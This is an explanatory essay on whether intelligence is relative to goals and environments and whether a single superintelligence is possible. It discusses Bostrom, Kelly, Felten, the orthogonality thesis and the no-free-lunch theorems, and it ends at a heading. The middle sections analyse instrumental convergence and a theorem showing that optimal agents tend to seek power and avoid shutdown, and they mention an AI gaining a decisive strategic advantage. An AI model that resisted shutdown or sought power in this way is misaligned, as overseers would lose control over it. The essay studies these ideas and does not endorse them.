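# Intelligence relative to goals and environments, and whether there can be a single superintelligence

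## What the argument claims, step by step

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind, usually a machine, that far outdoes people at thinking. In 1965, Alan Turing's colleague I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" that could surpass anyone at every intellectual activity, including designing better machines. The standard definition today comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) quote in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Bostrom calls a mind superintelligent if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". He worried that such a machine, if its aims differed from ours, might gain so much power that nobody could stop it.

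Critics often object to the idea of superintelligence itself. They argue that intelligence always means success at particular goals in a particular environment. Because no machine has unlimited computing power or foresight, they say, there will be many intelligences that are good at different things, and never one all-powerful mind. If they are right, the disasters people expect from such a mind will not happen.

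Bostrom's definition measures superintelligence against human performance, so a superintelligence need not be the best system possible, let alone able to do anything whatever, and "virtually all" allows for exceptions. In a lecture on the dangers of AI, Yorick Wilks (2019) explains that Bostrom has to mention many domains because machines have long outperformed humans in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, nonetheless takes Bostrom to predict an "almost omnipotent superintelligence". A reply published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, points out that Bostrom never says intelligence can be infinite or bring omnipotence.

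### Goals, environments, tasks and policies

Suppose a woman who drives to work has the goal of being at her desk by nine. The goal defines what counts as success. Her environment is everything outside her that determines what she observes and what her actions lead to, including the roads, the weather, the other drivers and her own car. The goal and the environment together make up her task. Her policy is the complete rule for what she does after every possible history of observations. For example, if the radio reports a crash on the ring road, she takes the bridge, and if the bridge is closed too, she turns back for the train. Any settled way of behaving amounts to such a rule, even though nobody writes it out.

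If the driver's goal changes to burning as little petrol as possible, racing round the ring road becomes a bad policy, even though the environment is the same. Her policy can also fail if the goal stays the same and the environment changes. In a city where she can't read the signs, she drives exactly as before and doesn't arrive until ten. We can't say whether her policy is clever until we specify the task.

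Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, defines intelligence relative to a task. In a long 2016 discussion of Bostrom's book, he complained that Bostrom never defines intelligence, and proposed that it is using information to make decisions that save energy in pursuit of a given task. By energy he meant free energy, the kind available to do work. After readers objected that his wording was sloppy, he added a clarification that the definition holds for a given task. The clarification was needed because, if saving energy were the whole of intelligence, a stone would count as highly intelligent.

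A task-relative definition of intelligence can cover many tasks. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, measure intelligence by an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They accept that an agent that is intelligent in this sense may not be the best possible in any specific environment, particularly before it has had time to learn. A definition can also tie intelligence to ever smaller pieces of context. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) considers Otto, a man who uses a notebook to find his way around. If every change of context makes a new agent, then Otto in the morning and Otto in the evening are different agents, and nobody can say which is more intelligent. The paper avoids this problem by letting some features of the context vary while the agent stays the same. Any definition that makes intelligence relative to tasks needs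 some such allowance, or it can't be used to compare even one person's intelligence at different times.

### The six steps

The full argument has no single author. Put together from its various versions, it runs like this:

1. Intelligence is success at a task, that is, at some goal in some environment.
2. Success at one task need not carry over to others.
3. Every real system has finite time, memory and energy for choosing its actions. This condition is bounded computation, and it forces trade-offs: what a system spends on some tasks it cannot spend on others.
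4. No system is clairvoyant. None knows how uncertain matters will turn out before it acts, so none foresees enough to succeed at everything.
5. So there are many intelligences, and none is omnipotent.
6. So scenarios of catastrophe built on one omnipotent system fail.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel, two philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, give the closest recent statement of the opening steps. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they argue that no finite entity could achieve all possible goals in all possible environments. In the deep sea or the centre of a star, nearly all human plans would fail. A server running a language model would do no better in a desert without a power supply. In their view, calling the model stupid for that would be as unfair as a dolphin calling humans stupid for being poor at echolocation.

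François Chollet, the creator of the Keras software library, went further in a 2017 essay, arguing that general intelligence does not exist and that human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human. Late in 2025 the AI researcher Yann LeCun said much the same in a podcast interview. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly told LeCun he was wrong and, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence means acting well in every environment that a computer program could generate, whereas Hassabis uses "general intelligence" to mean the ability to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

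Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that even if brains could in principle compute anything, their finite memory, time and attention limit them to a tiny fraction of the possible problems. The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Hassabis grants that any finite system must specialise to some degree, and nobody in the exchange thinks people are universal. Their remaining disagreement is over whether "general" is the right word for something that falls short of universal, and Bostrom's definition doesn't depend on the answer.

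Goldfeder and colleagues illustrate the trade-offs with a finite amount of energy spread over infinitely many tasks, so that the share for each goes to zero. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues from biology in *Superintelligence is a free lunch*, an essay in The Intrinsic Perspective that he first published in 2017. He considers an organism fitter in every environment than whatever lives there now. It would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria at deep-sea vents, multiply faster than bacteria do and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel says such an organism can be defined but could not exist, and he thinks the same of superintelligence. Lawrence also suspected that improving one human ability might worsen another.

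Lawrence argued that errors accumulate as a forecast reaches further ahead. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* makes a related argument from chaos, the tendency of some systems to turn tiny initial differences into large ones. A forecaster can still get the statistics of a simple chaotic system right while missing particular events, but in more complicated systems the statistics may also shift unpredictably.

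Step 5 contains two conclusions that rest on different premises. The conclusion that no system is omnipotent follows from the limits on foresight alone, assuming that success at some tasks depends on knowing what nobody can know. The conclusion that there are many intelligences comes from the premises about tasks and trade-offs. Neither is very controversial, and Bostrom's own book describes more than one kind of superintelligence, but people disagree about what these conclusions rule out.

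### Kelly's missing ladder and Felten's center fielder

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) popularized the argument in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He lists five assumptions behind the expectation of a superhuman machine and sets a "heresy" against each. The leading heresy is that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. Kelly compares the usual picture of intelligence to a ladder, with animals on the lower rungs, people above them and AI about to climb past. He says biologists gave up the ladder of evolution because all living species, including cockroaches and bacteria, are equally evolved. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human can do, but it is less intelligent than humans in most other ways.

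Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, replied in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He leaves open Kelly's claim that intelligence has many dimensions, but flatly denies that "smarter than humans" would then be meaningless. He gives the example of playing center field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, hitting accurately and hitting with power. These are different skills, yet every major league center fielder is better at the job than Felten, because every one of them is better than him at each skill.

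Felten relies on the dominance relation. One system dominates another on a stated set of tasks if it does at least as well on every task in the set and better on at least one. Dominance needs no common scale, weights or total score. Often neither system dominates the other, as with the squirrel and the octopus, but when one does, "smarter" has a clear meaning. Felten adds that all five of Kelly's heresies could be true and superintelligence could still exist, since it only has to outperform us and needn't be humanlike or limitless.

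A reader of Felten's post raised a fair difficulty. We know the component skills of center fielding and can measure them, but we probably can't do the same for intelligence. That makes it hard to confirm that a machine dominates us, though the claim is still meaningful. Kelly's own essay relies on such comparisons. His catalogue of possible minds includes one like a human mind but faster, and one that can create "a greater mind".

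Kelly predicts that no single entity will do everything better than we do, just as no single machine today can outdo an average person at every physical feat. If he is right, there can be no superintelligence. Felten's example shows that the lack of a single ladder of intelligence doesn't support this prediction. The prediction has to rest on trade-offs, or what Kelly calls the engineer's maxim that you cannot optimize every dimension. Near the end, he allows that he could be wrong.

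### Three meanings of "a single superintelligence"

Kelly and Felten were partly arguing about different things, and the phrase "a single superintelligence" invites that. It can mean

- a single scale, on which every mind has a place above or below every other;
- a single best system, which no other system beats at anything;
- a single prevailing agent, which gets its way against all others whether they like it or not.

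Someone who denies that there is a single scale of intelligence can still believe in a single best system. That system would be more intelligent than both the squirrel and the octopus, even though neither animal ranks above the other. An agent could also prevail over all others without such a scale, because winning a contest for power takes only the abilities that matter in that contest.

Even if no system is best at everything, a scale is still possible. The decathlon turns ten events into points and ranks every athlete by the total, though the champion would lose most of those events to specialists. The points table is a convention, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel would say that any such table for intelligence is arbitrary. That is a separate objection, since it would stand even if one system won everything. A prevailing agent also remains possible, just as humanity decides what happens to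 most squirrel habitats even though humans can't match squirrels at gathering acorns.

Denying that any one agent will prevail doesn't settle whether there can be a single superintelligence in the other two senses. The world's best chess engine, for example, has no power over anyone. A system could be best at everything and still work as a tool, or run as thousands of copies for owners who keep one another in check. In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler describes a future of AI services, some of them potentially superintelligent, with language translation as one of his examples.

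Bostrom's catastrophe requires an agent that prevails over all others, but his definition of superintelligence does not. The forum essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) reconstructs his case as a series of premises. One is that somebody will probably build a superintelligence, and another is that some superintelligent agent will probably gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that no power on Earth could stop it doing as it pleased. The essay also argues that Bostrom switches between three notions of intelligence: the whole range of human cognitive abilities, a quantity on a single dimension, and skill at prediction and planning. Only the second requires Kelly's ladder. According to the essay, Bostrom relies on this notion when he argues that a machine could increase its own intelligence explosively, so an objection to the ladder weakens that argument somewhat but does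 not affect his definition.

### Best at nothing, very good at everything

The main gap in the argument lies between "every task has its own best system" and "no system is very good at all of them". The second does not follow from the first. Write $P(s,t)$ for the score of system $s$ on task $t$. If every task has a different winner, then

$$\text{for every } s \text{ there are a task } t \text{ and a rival } r \text{ with } P(r,t) > P(s,t).$$

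To exclude a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, one would need something else:

$$\text{for every } s,\ P(s,t) \text{ is not far above } P(\text{human},t) \text{ on a good share of the tasks } t \text{ people care about.}$$

The rival in the upper line can be a specialist that is useless at everything except one task, while the rival in the lower line is a human. Suppose there are three tasks, each with a specialist that scores 100 on it and 5 on the other two, and a person scores 40 on each. A generalist that scores 90 on each task loses to a specialist every time, but more than doubles the person's score on all three.

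Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, works through a less artificial case in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The task is to predict a coin that may be biased. If the coin lands heads 73 percent of the time, nothing beats a predictor that always gives heads a 73 percent chance. A coin that lands heads 7 percent of the time has a different ideal predictor, and so on for every possible bias. Laplace's rule of succession starts without knowing the bias. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, the rule assigns the next head a probability of

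$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}.$$

Before any flips, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of one half. After 146 heads and 54 tails, it gives 147/202, or about 72.8 percent. The specialist still predicts its own coin slightly better, mostly because of the early flips. On the 7 percent coin, however, the specialist keeps predicting 73 percent, while Laplace's rule adjusts. So although each coin has its own best predictor, one general predictor does nearly as well on each.

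This shows that the inference is invalid, but not that real tasks are like coins. Yudkowsky acknowledges that Laplace's rule never detects the pattern in a sequence that strictly alternates heads and tails. He thinks people are more general than the rule because they do notice such patterns, and more general than octopuses because they have walked on the Moon, where no human ancestor ever lived.

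A system can also get around the limits of its own skills by relying on others, as the driver lost in a strange city can take a taxi. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter on the forms superintelligence might take, reports that these forms differ in what they can do directly but can all carry out the same tasks indirectly, because each could eventually lead to the others. If that is right, step 2 is less of a problem for a system that is poor at some task but good at building specialists than for one that must do everything itself.

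To close the gap, the argument needs a premise about where humans stand. A system is Pareto optimal on a set of tasks if no other system dominates it there, so it can improve on one task only by getting worse at another. If people were Pareto optimal, or close to it, on the tasks they care about, the trade-offs would exclude a machine that beats us at all of them. Kelly hints at this premise when he asks why we couldn't already be at the maximum, but he offers no evidence that we are. A reader commenting on Hoel's essay objected that the theorems Hoel cites don't stop humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, and that there may be a boundary where every gain requires a loss, with humanity a long way short of it. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post written against Kelly and Hoel, gives reasons to think humans are far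 from that boundary. Brains have to fit through birth canals, run on little energy and manage the social life of an ape, and a machine could give up all of that to do better at other tasks.

Some of the best evidence comes from people who stress specialisation. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, isn't actually any good at chess, because programs that play far better are not particularly difficult to write. So people are nowhere near the limit at chess. The goal they set for the field is a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that we can do. Apart from the emphasis on learning, that is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, and they reach it from the same premises that are supposed to make superintelligence impossible. Lawrence thought machine intelligence would reach a limit, but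 he tended to agree with Bostrom that the limit is far above us. Hoel still holds that true superintelligence is impossible, but in a later note to his essay he grants that individual AI systems now do very well across multiple tasks, and he expects to see general AI equivalent to a human in his lifetime.

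## Intelligence relative to a goal

The argument starts from the claim that intelligence means success at some goal in some environment. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe a simple game that we can use to test this claim. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle, the player guesses how many will show heads. A player who guesses right keeps both coins. If the coins are fair, one head comes up half the time, and zero and two heads each come up a quarter of the time. The best policy is therefore to always guess one head, which earns an average of 50 cents a round, compared with 25 cents for always guessing zero.

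Now suppose the rules change, and the player gets a dollar for each wrong guess. The coins behave as before, but guessing one head is now the worst policy, because it is wrong only half the time, while guessing zero is wrong three times out of four. A spectator who doesn't know the rules can't tell whether someone who guesses zero all evening is playing well or badly.

Legg and Hutter accept that an agent without a goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but they say that nobody could observe its intelligence and that it would have no practical consequence. How agents rank in intelligence also depends on the goal chosen. Legg and Hutter remark that if success were measured by number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

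Defining intelligence relative to a goal risks triviality, because every behaviour is perfect for some goal, if only the goal of behaving that way. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong offers a rough test: an agent really has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, ice cream is among its goals. The spectator could apply this test by slipping in coins that nearly always land tails. A player trying to guess wrong would soon switch from guessing zero to guessing two, while one who kept guessing zero would either want something else or not be paying attention.

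### Goals as inputs

We need a goal to judge behaviour, but one system can serve many goals. Anyone who knows the rules can play both versions of the coin game, and a route planner can use one map to find a route to any address. The driver types in a destination, which determines what counts as success, and the rest of the program stays the same. The destination is part of what the planner observes, so a single policy covers every address in the country.

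A system like this needs two parts that it can reuse. One is a world model, a store of information about what leads to what, which in a route planner is the map. The other is a planner in the narrow sense, a procedure that searches the model for the best course of action by whatever standard comes in. The division of labour fits on one line:

$$V_R^{\pi} = \sum_s f^{\pi}(s)\,R(s).$$

Here $f^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected time the system spends in state $s$ under policy $\pi$, with later time counting for less, and $R(s)$ is the reward the goal assigns to that state. The world model supplies $f$, the goal supplies $R$, and the planner picks the policy with the highest total $V$, so a new goal requires changing only $R$.

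Either part can fail when it is reused for another goal. A map without kerbs and gradients may be good enough for routing a lorry but not a wheelchair. A procedure that quickly finds the shortest way to one town may be useless for finding the shortest tour of forty towns.

An agent also needs some way to receive its goal. Legg and Hutter note that building the goal in limits the agent to that one goal. We can tell people what we want in words, but this works poorly with animals such as cats. Their solution is a reward signal, a number that indicates how good the agent's current situation is, and the Legg-Hutter score also uses one. The agent's goal is then fixed in a narrow sense, as a dog may always want treats, but flexible in a broader sense, because the trainer decides which tricks earn them. The drawback is that an animal may fail a reward-based test because it hasn't worked out what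 the task is.

Armstrong describes the classical rational agent in much the same way. It receives a utility function and uses the same methods to plan, analyse data and compute expected results, whatever the function is. He adds that neural networks, genetic algorithms and human beings don't have this tidy design. How easily any of them can take on a new goal is an empirical matter, but many goals don't in principle require many systems. No system, however intelligent, can satisfy opposed goals at the same moment, such as guessing right and guessing wrong in the same round.

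### The orthogonality thesis

Much of the worry about superintelligence depends on separating intelligence from goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposes the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph on which nearly every point is a possible agent. One such agent might be brilliant and care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

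The graph makes sense only if we can state an agent's level of intelligence separately from its goal. Bostrom therefore defines intelligence as something like skill at "prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but Bostrom argues that the man could still be superb at arranging his life so that all the pain fell on Tuesdays.

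Read strictly, the claim that intelligence is relative to goals means that intelligence is only success at particular goals. The sand counter's intelligence and a novelist's would then have no common measure, and the thesis would be meaningless rather than false. But we also couldn't say that a lawyer who retrains as a doctor brought her intelligence with her. Most people would say that she did, and a reusable world model and planner are good candidates for what she brought.

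On a looser reading, we need a goal to observe intelligence, but the ability we observe may serve other goals too. This reading is compatible with the orthogonality thesis and does not support the conclusion that there must be many intelligences.

Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long. Nor can an agent function if its goal takes five planets' worth of material to describe, or twenty years to check each time. He sets such cases aside and claims that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any other final goal. He mainly argues that denying this commits one to extraordinary claims. For some goal, a human society desperate to build an efficient machine that pursued it would have to fail, even with a million years and vast resources. Armstrong admits that his arguments don't prove the thesis for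 machines we could actually build, but he thinks they make it much more likely.

Even if the thesis is true, it doesn't show that a single system can take any goal as an input. Each point on Bostrom's graph represents a separate agent, and the sand counter may be unable to switch to writing fiction.

### Subgoals that different goals share

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will often have the same intermediate goals. An agent can usually do more for its final goal if it continues to exist and keeps that goal. Better reasoning, better technology and more resources usually help as well. A sand counter and a paperclip maker would both find these useful.

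This suggests a common core of ability, because a system that was good at getting such things would have a head start on almost any goal. However, agents that share a subgoal share an ability only if they can reach the subgoal in the same way. A surgeon and a footballer both want money, but they earn it with skills that hardly overlap. Some of Bostrom's examples do meet this condition. A more efficient algorithm that speeds up a program's thinking would be useful whatever the program was thinking about.

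Bostrom says that which mental abilities are useful depends on an agent's goal and situation. For example, the larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. An agent with reliable expert advice may likewise need little intelligence of its own, and one that arrives after its rivals have taken all the resources may have nothing left to acquire.

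### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, using Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a finite number of states. The agent always knows which state it is in, and each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities. A goal assigns a reward to every state, and the agent follows a policy that is optimal for its goal.

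Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure the power of a state $s$ by how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions $R$:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^{*}(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

$V_R^{*}$ is the highest total reward available from $s$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can't affect, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay forever or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

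The theorem concerns what is optimal for most goals, where "most" means most of the ways to assign the same set of rewards to different states. Suppose a machine cares only about its average reward in the long run, and it can end up permanently in one of three states. One is shutdown, and the machine can reach the other two only by avoiding shutdown. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, and in the other four the optimal policy is to stay on.

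Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the futures open after one action include a copy of all the futures open after another. Then each assignment of rewards that favours the smaller set can be paired with one that favours the larger set, by swapping the rewards of matching states. So at least as many assignments favour the larger set as favour the smaller one, and sometimes more do if the larger set has extra futures that are best for some goal.

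One form of the result holds however much the agent cares about the future, but it requires the match to cover everything that happens on the way, and few environments are that symmetrical. Another form applies to agents that maximise their long-run average reward. It requires a match only between the places where the agent can end up, provided these don't overlap with its other long-run options. In the paper's Pac-Man example, walking into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, whereas staying alive leaves thousands of other outcomes open. Not dying immediately is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them are nothing like the game's own scoring.

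All this holds for optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated settings, and that in most real tasks the agent can't observe everything. They expect their main conclusions to carry over but haven't proved it. The theorem also counts every shuffling of the rewards equally, although designers aren't equally likely to choose each one.

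Seeking power can also be the wrong move for most goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first action is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions. This can happen when the more powerful state is a slower route to most goals. For example, a traveller might be able to reach three towns from a main station but only two from a branch station. If the branch line is quicker to those two, the branch station is the better first stop for two of the three destinations.

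The theorem supports the idea of shared subgoals better than the idea of a common core of ability. It assumes that agents already act optimally, whatever skills that takes, so it does not show whether the skills needed for one goal would help with another.

### Lawrence's objection to simple goals

In his discussion of Bostrom's book, Lawrence argued that an AI with a simple final goal wouldn't be a superintelligence, which he took to be something that outperforms us in every respect. Even the simplest human combines many goals, some of them conflicting, and weighs them by values that develop over generations and within a lifetime. Lawrence thought we need this variety because our environment keeps changing, and that a machine without it would do worse than people in at least one critical respect.

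But a simple goal can take a lot of competence to pursue. An agent seriously pursuing the goal "calculate as many digits of pi as possible" would need computer chips, electricity and money, and would have to understand what the people who own these things want in order to deal with them. The agent's plans can change while its final goal stays the same. Bostrom expects an intelligent agent to revise its subgoals routinely as it learns more, so a changing environment poses no special difficulty for an agent with a simple goal.

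Lawrence also counted values and morals as part of intelligence. If a superintelligence must be better than us at wanting a sensible mixture of things, then no sand counter is a superintelligence. But withholding that name doesn't limit what the machine could do. Armstrong defines a superhuman AI by its performance, such as doing the best research, writing the most successful novels and motivating employees better than anyone else. A machine could use an understanding of human values to do all of these without sharing those values, much as a confidence trickster understands what his victims care about.

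Lawrence has a stronger case about extreme behaviour. In the 2012 paper, Bostrom imagines an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it keeps using resources to check the count. Lawrence, responding to a similar idea in the book, answered that the intelligent reaction to uncertainty is often to hold back and save energy. The disagreement depends on whether checking has a downside for the agent. Bostrom's agent keeps checking only if it loses nothing relevant by doing so and has nothing better to do. If its goal also counted energy use as a loss, it would eventually stop.

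### Where goals come from

In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) think that any definition of intelligence that starts from a given goal leaves out something important, which is choosing the goal. A route planner, for example, never has to decide where to go. They argue that to define a goal is to define a problem, and that a mind that only solves problems it already has can't be fully general. They find the idea of a "universal goal" that includes all others absurd, because any series of actions that served one part of it would harm another part.

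In their view, intelligence begins earlier, when the problems form. They call this open-ended intelligence, a process of making sense of the world in which an agent, its surroundings and its goals gradually become distinct. The usual account also leaves out cases where two agents meet without knowing each other's goals, and those goals form only as the agents interact.

We value clever people partly for choosing good problems, but we judge those choices by some standard, as when a supervisor tells a student that her research question is dull. A standard for good problems is itself a goal, if a broad one. Without a standard, nobody could say that one open-ended process was more intelligent than another. Weinbaum and Veitas themselves say that their concept "can never be spoken of clearly". They give a good reason to doubt that a system with a given goal could be completely general, but no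 good reason to doubt that it could far outperform us.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, a preprint from August, Heylighen (2026) explains goals through biology, arguing that the values of living things evolved as stand-ins for natural selection. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Evolution accumulated many such checks without combining them into a single score. They often conflict, which Heylighen considers an advantage. If an animal approaching food hears a twig crack, fear can take over and make it run. Competing values also keep any one of them from pushing behaviour to an extreme.

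This fits Lawrence's picture of intelligent creatures with many goals. But one reward function can cover several concerns, by placing a high value on eating when the animal is starving and on running when it hears a predator. Heylighen answers that real situations involve too many interacting variables for anyone to specify or compute such a function completely. That is a reason to build machines without such a function, but not a reason to expect many separate intelligences, since a single animal can have many values that help it cope with many situations.

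Heylighen also rejects both of Bostrom's theses as accounts of real-world intelligence. He argues that a mind that kept its knowledge separate from its values would run into the frame problem, the impossibility of examining everything that might be relevant. He estimates that there are about $4 \times 10^{88}$ possible chess games and $10^{2000}$ possible 500-word answers to a prompt. Values narrow the possibilities by directing attention to what is relevant. In his view, language models avoid the frame problem because they learn human knowledge and human values together from text, so a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest people as raw material. A machine whose only goal was making paperclips would have to consider every possible obstacle, from termites to sunspots, and would never finish.

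Heylighen's chess example counts against him. Chess programs pursue one simple goal and play far better than people, without examining $10^{88}$ games. They use rough estimates of which positions are promising, and those estimates serve the goal of winning. Heylighen accepts that shortcuts like this work, but he says they tend to depend on the particular type of problem. Even so, what an agent pays attention to needn't reveal its final goal, since a locksmith and a burglar can notice the same lock but want different things.

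Heylighen's discussion of misuse raises the same difficulty. He grants that criminals may ask a language model for help with a bomb or a blackmail note, and that developers have to train it to refuse. If a model acquired good values along with its knowledge, it would need much less of that training. Heylighen also calls language models "allotelic", meaning that their goals come from the people who use them, so by his own account a language model is a single system that takes its goals as inputs.

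## The no-free-lunch theorems and what they leave open

A system that can take on many goals still has to cope with many environments, and step 2 of the argument holds that success at one task need not carry over to others. The best-known support for this step comes from the no-free-lunch theorems, which Hoel, for one, cites against superintelligence. According to these theorems, all methods of searching or learning, including random guessing, perform equally well when we average their results uniformly over every possible problem.

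### Three points and eight functions

Three points in a row each hold a 0 or a 1. There are eight ways to fill them, from 000 to 111, and each way is a function, a rule that gives every point a value. A searcher wants to find a 1 in as few tries as possible. It sees only the values of the points it has tried, and it never tries a point twice.

Suppose the searcher starts at the left point. That point holds a 1 in four of the eight functions, so the searcher succeeds on its first try in those four. The remaining functions are 000, 001, 010 and 011. The middle and right points each hold a 1 in two of them, so whichever point the searcher tries next, it finds its first 1 on the second try in two cases. The last point holds a 1 in one of the two functions left. Every searcher gets the same tally, wherever it starts: four successes on the first try, two on the second, one on the third and one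 failure.

If only the four functions that never decrease from left to right are allowed (000, 001, 011 and 111), starting at the right succeeds on the first try in three cases out of four, and starting at the left in only one. If the functions never increase, the ranking reverses.

| First point tried | All eight functions | Never decreasing | Never increasing | Exactly one 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
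| Left | 4 of 8 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| Middle | 4 of 8 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| Right | 4 of 8 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 3 |

So no search order is best without assumptions about the environment, but structure shared by the functions can make some orders better than others. It doesn't always do this. In the last column, every function has a 1 at exactly one point, but knowing this doesn't help in choosing where to look.

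### The theorem for search

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the general result. They assume a finite set $X$ of points and a finite set $Y$ of values, so the number of possible functions is finite too. A search method $a$ takes the points it has tried, together with their values, and picks a new point. Write $d_m$ for the list of values it has seen after $m$ tries. Then for any two methods $a_1$ and $a_2$,

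$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2).$$

Here $P(d_m \mid f, m, a)$ is the probability that method $a$ produces the list $d_m$ when the function is $f$, and the sum counts every function once. Since the two sides are equal for every possible list, they are also equal for any score based on the list, such as the best value found so far.

The proof repeats the reasoning about the three points. After $m$ tries, pick any untried point $x$ and any value $y$. The number of functions that fit everything seen so far and also have the value $y$ at $x$ is

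$$|Y|^{|X|-m-1},$$

where $|X|$ and $|Y|$ are the numbers of points and values. This number is the same for every $x$ and every $y$. The values already seen therefore carry no information about the rest, and no choice of the next point beats any other. A method that climbs towards higher values finds the maximum no faster, on average, than one that heads downhill.

It follows that no method dominates another on the full set of functions, because a method that did at least as well everywhere and better somewhere would have a higher total. Every method is therefore Pareto optimal on this set, including random guessing. Pareto optimality here thus doesn't show that a method is good, so the result supports step 2 less strongly than it seems to.

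Methods can also tie under averages that aren't uniform over all functions. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) gives the exact condition, which Igel and Toussaint had proved earlier. All methods tie on every measure of performance if and only if any two functions with the same values in a different order are equally likely. This condition holds for an equal average over the functions with exactly one 1, but not for an equal average over the functions that never decrease, because those include 001 but not 100.

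The theorem also assumes that no searcher tries the same point twice. A searcher that keeps checking the left point finds a 1 in only four of the eight functions, while one that remembers where it has looked finds a 1 in seven. Memory is therefore a general ability that helps even on the uniform average, but the theorem leaves out this advantage by assuming that every searcher remembers its past tries. Wolpert and Macready also count only tries and ignore the time a method spends choosing each one, so their theorem can't support step 3, which is about how much computation is needed.

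Two methods that perform equally well on average are not necessarily interchangeable. Wolpert and Macready construct a pair in which one method beats the other by a wide margin on one function and never loses by as much on any function. Their averages are still equal because the first method loses narrowly more often.

### Learning from examples

Wolpert had already proved a similar theorem for learning, in which a method sees some examples and guesses the rest. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the idea with a learner that predicts each morning whether that day's bowl of oatmeal will be tasty, based on how the earlier bowls turned out. Over three days there are eight possible histories, just as there were eight functions on three points. There are 128 ways to predict, because a learner can face seven situations (one on the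 first day, two on the second and four on the third) and has two options in each.

Each of the 128 methods predicts all three days correctly in one history, two days in three histories, one day in three, and none in one. If all the histories are equally likely, each method is wrong half the time, whether it predicts that tomorrow will match today or differ from it.

The general theorem concerns cases that weren't among the training examples. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam’s Razor in Supervised Learning*, state a simple version. If every way of labelling the cases is equally likely and there are $|Y|$ possible labels, the expected share of errors on unseen cases is

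$$\frac{|Y|-1}{|Y|}$$

for every method and every set of training examples. With ten labels, for example, every method gets 90 percent of the unseen cases wrong, just as a blind guesser would.

Scientists often choose between learning methods by cross-validation. They hold back part of the data, train each method on the rest, and keep the method that best predicts the part they held back. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) compares a scientist who does this with one who keeps the method that predicts worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the two do equally well. Wolpert doubts that any scientist would work the second way, but he says nobody has yet formalized the assumption that makes it a bad idea.

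### What a gain has to cost

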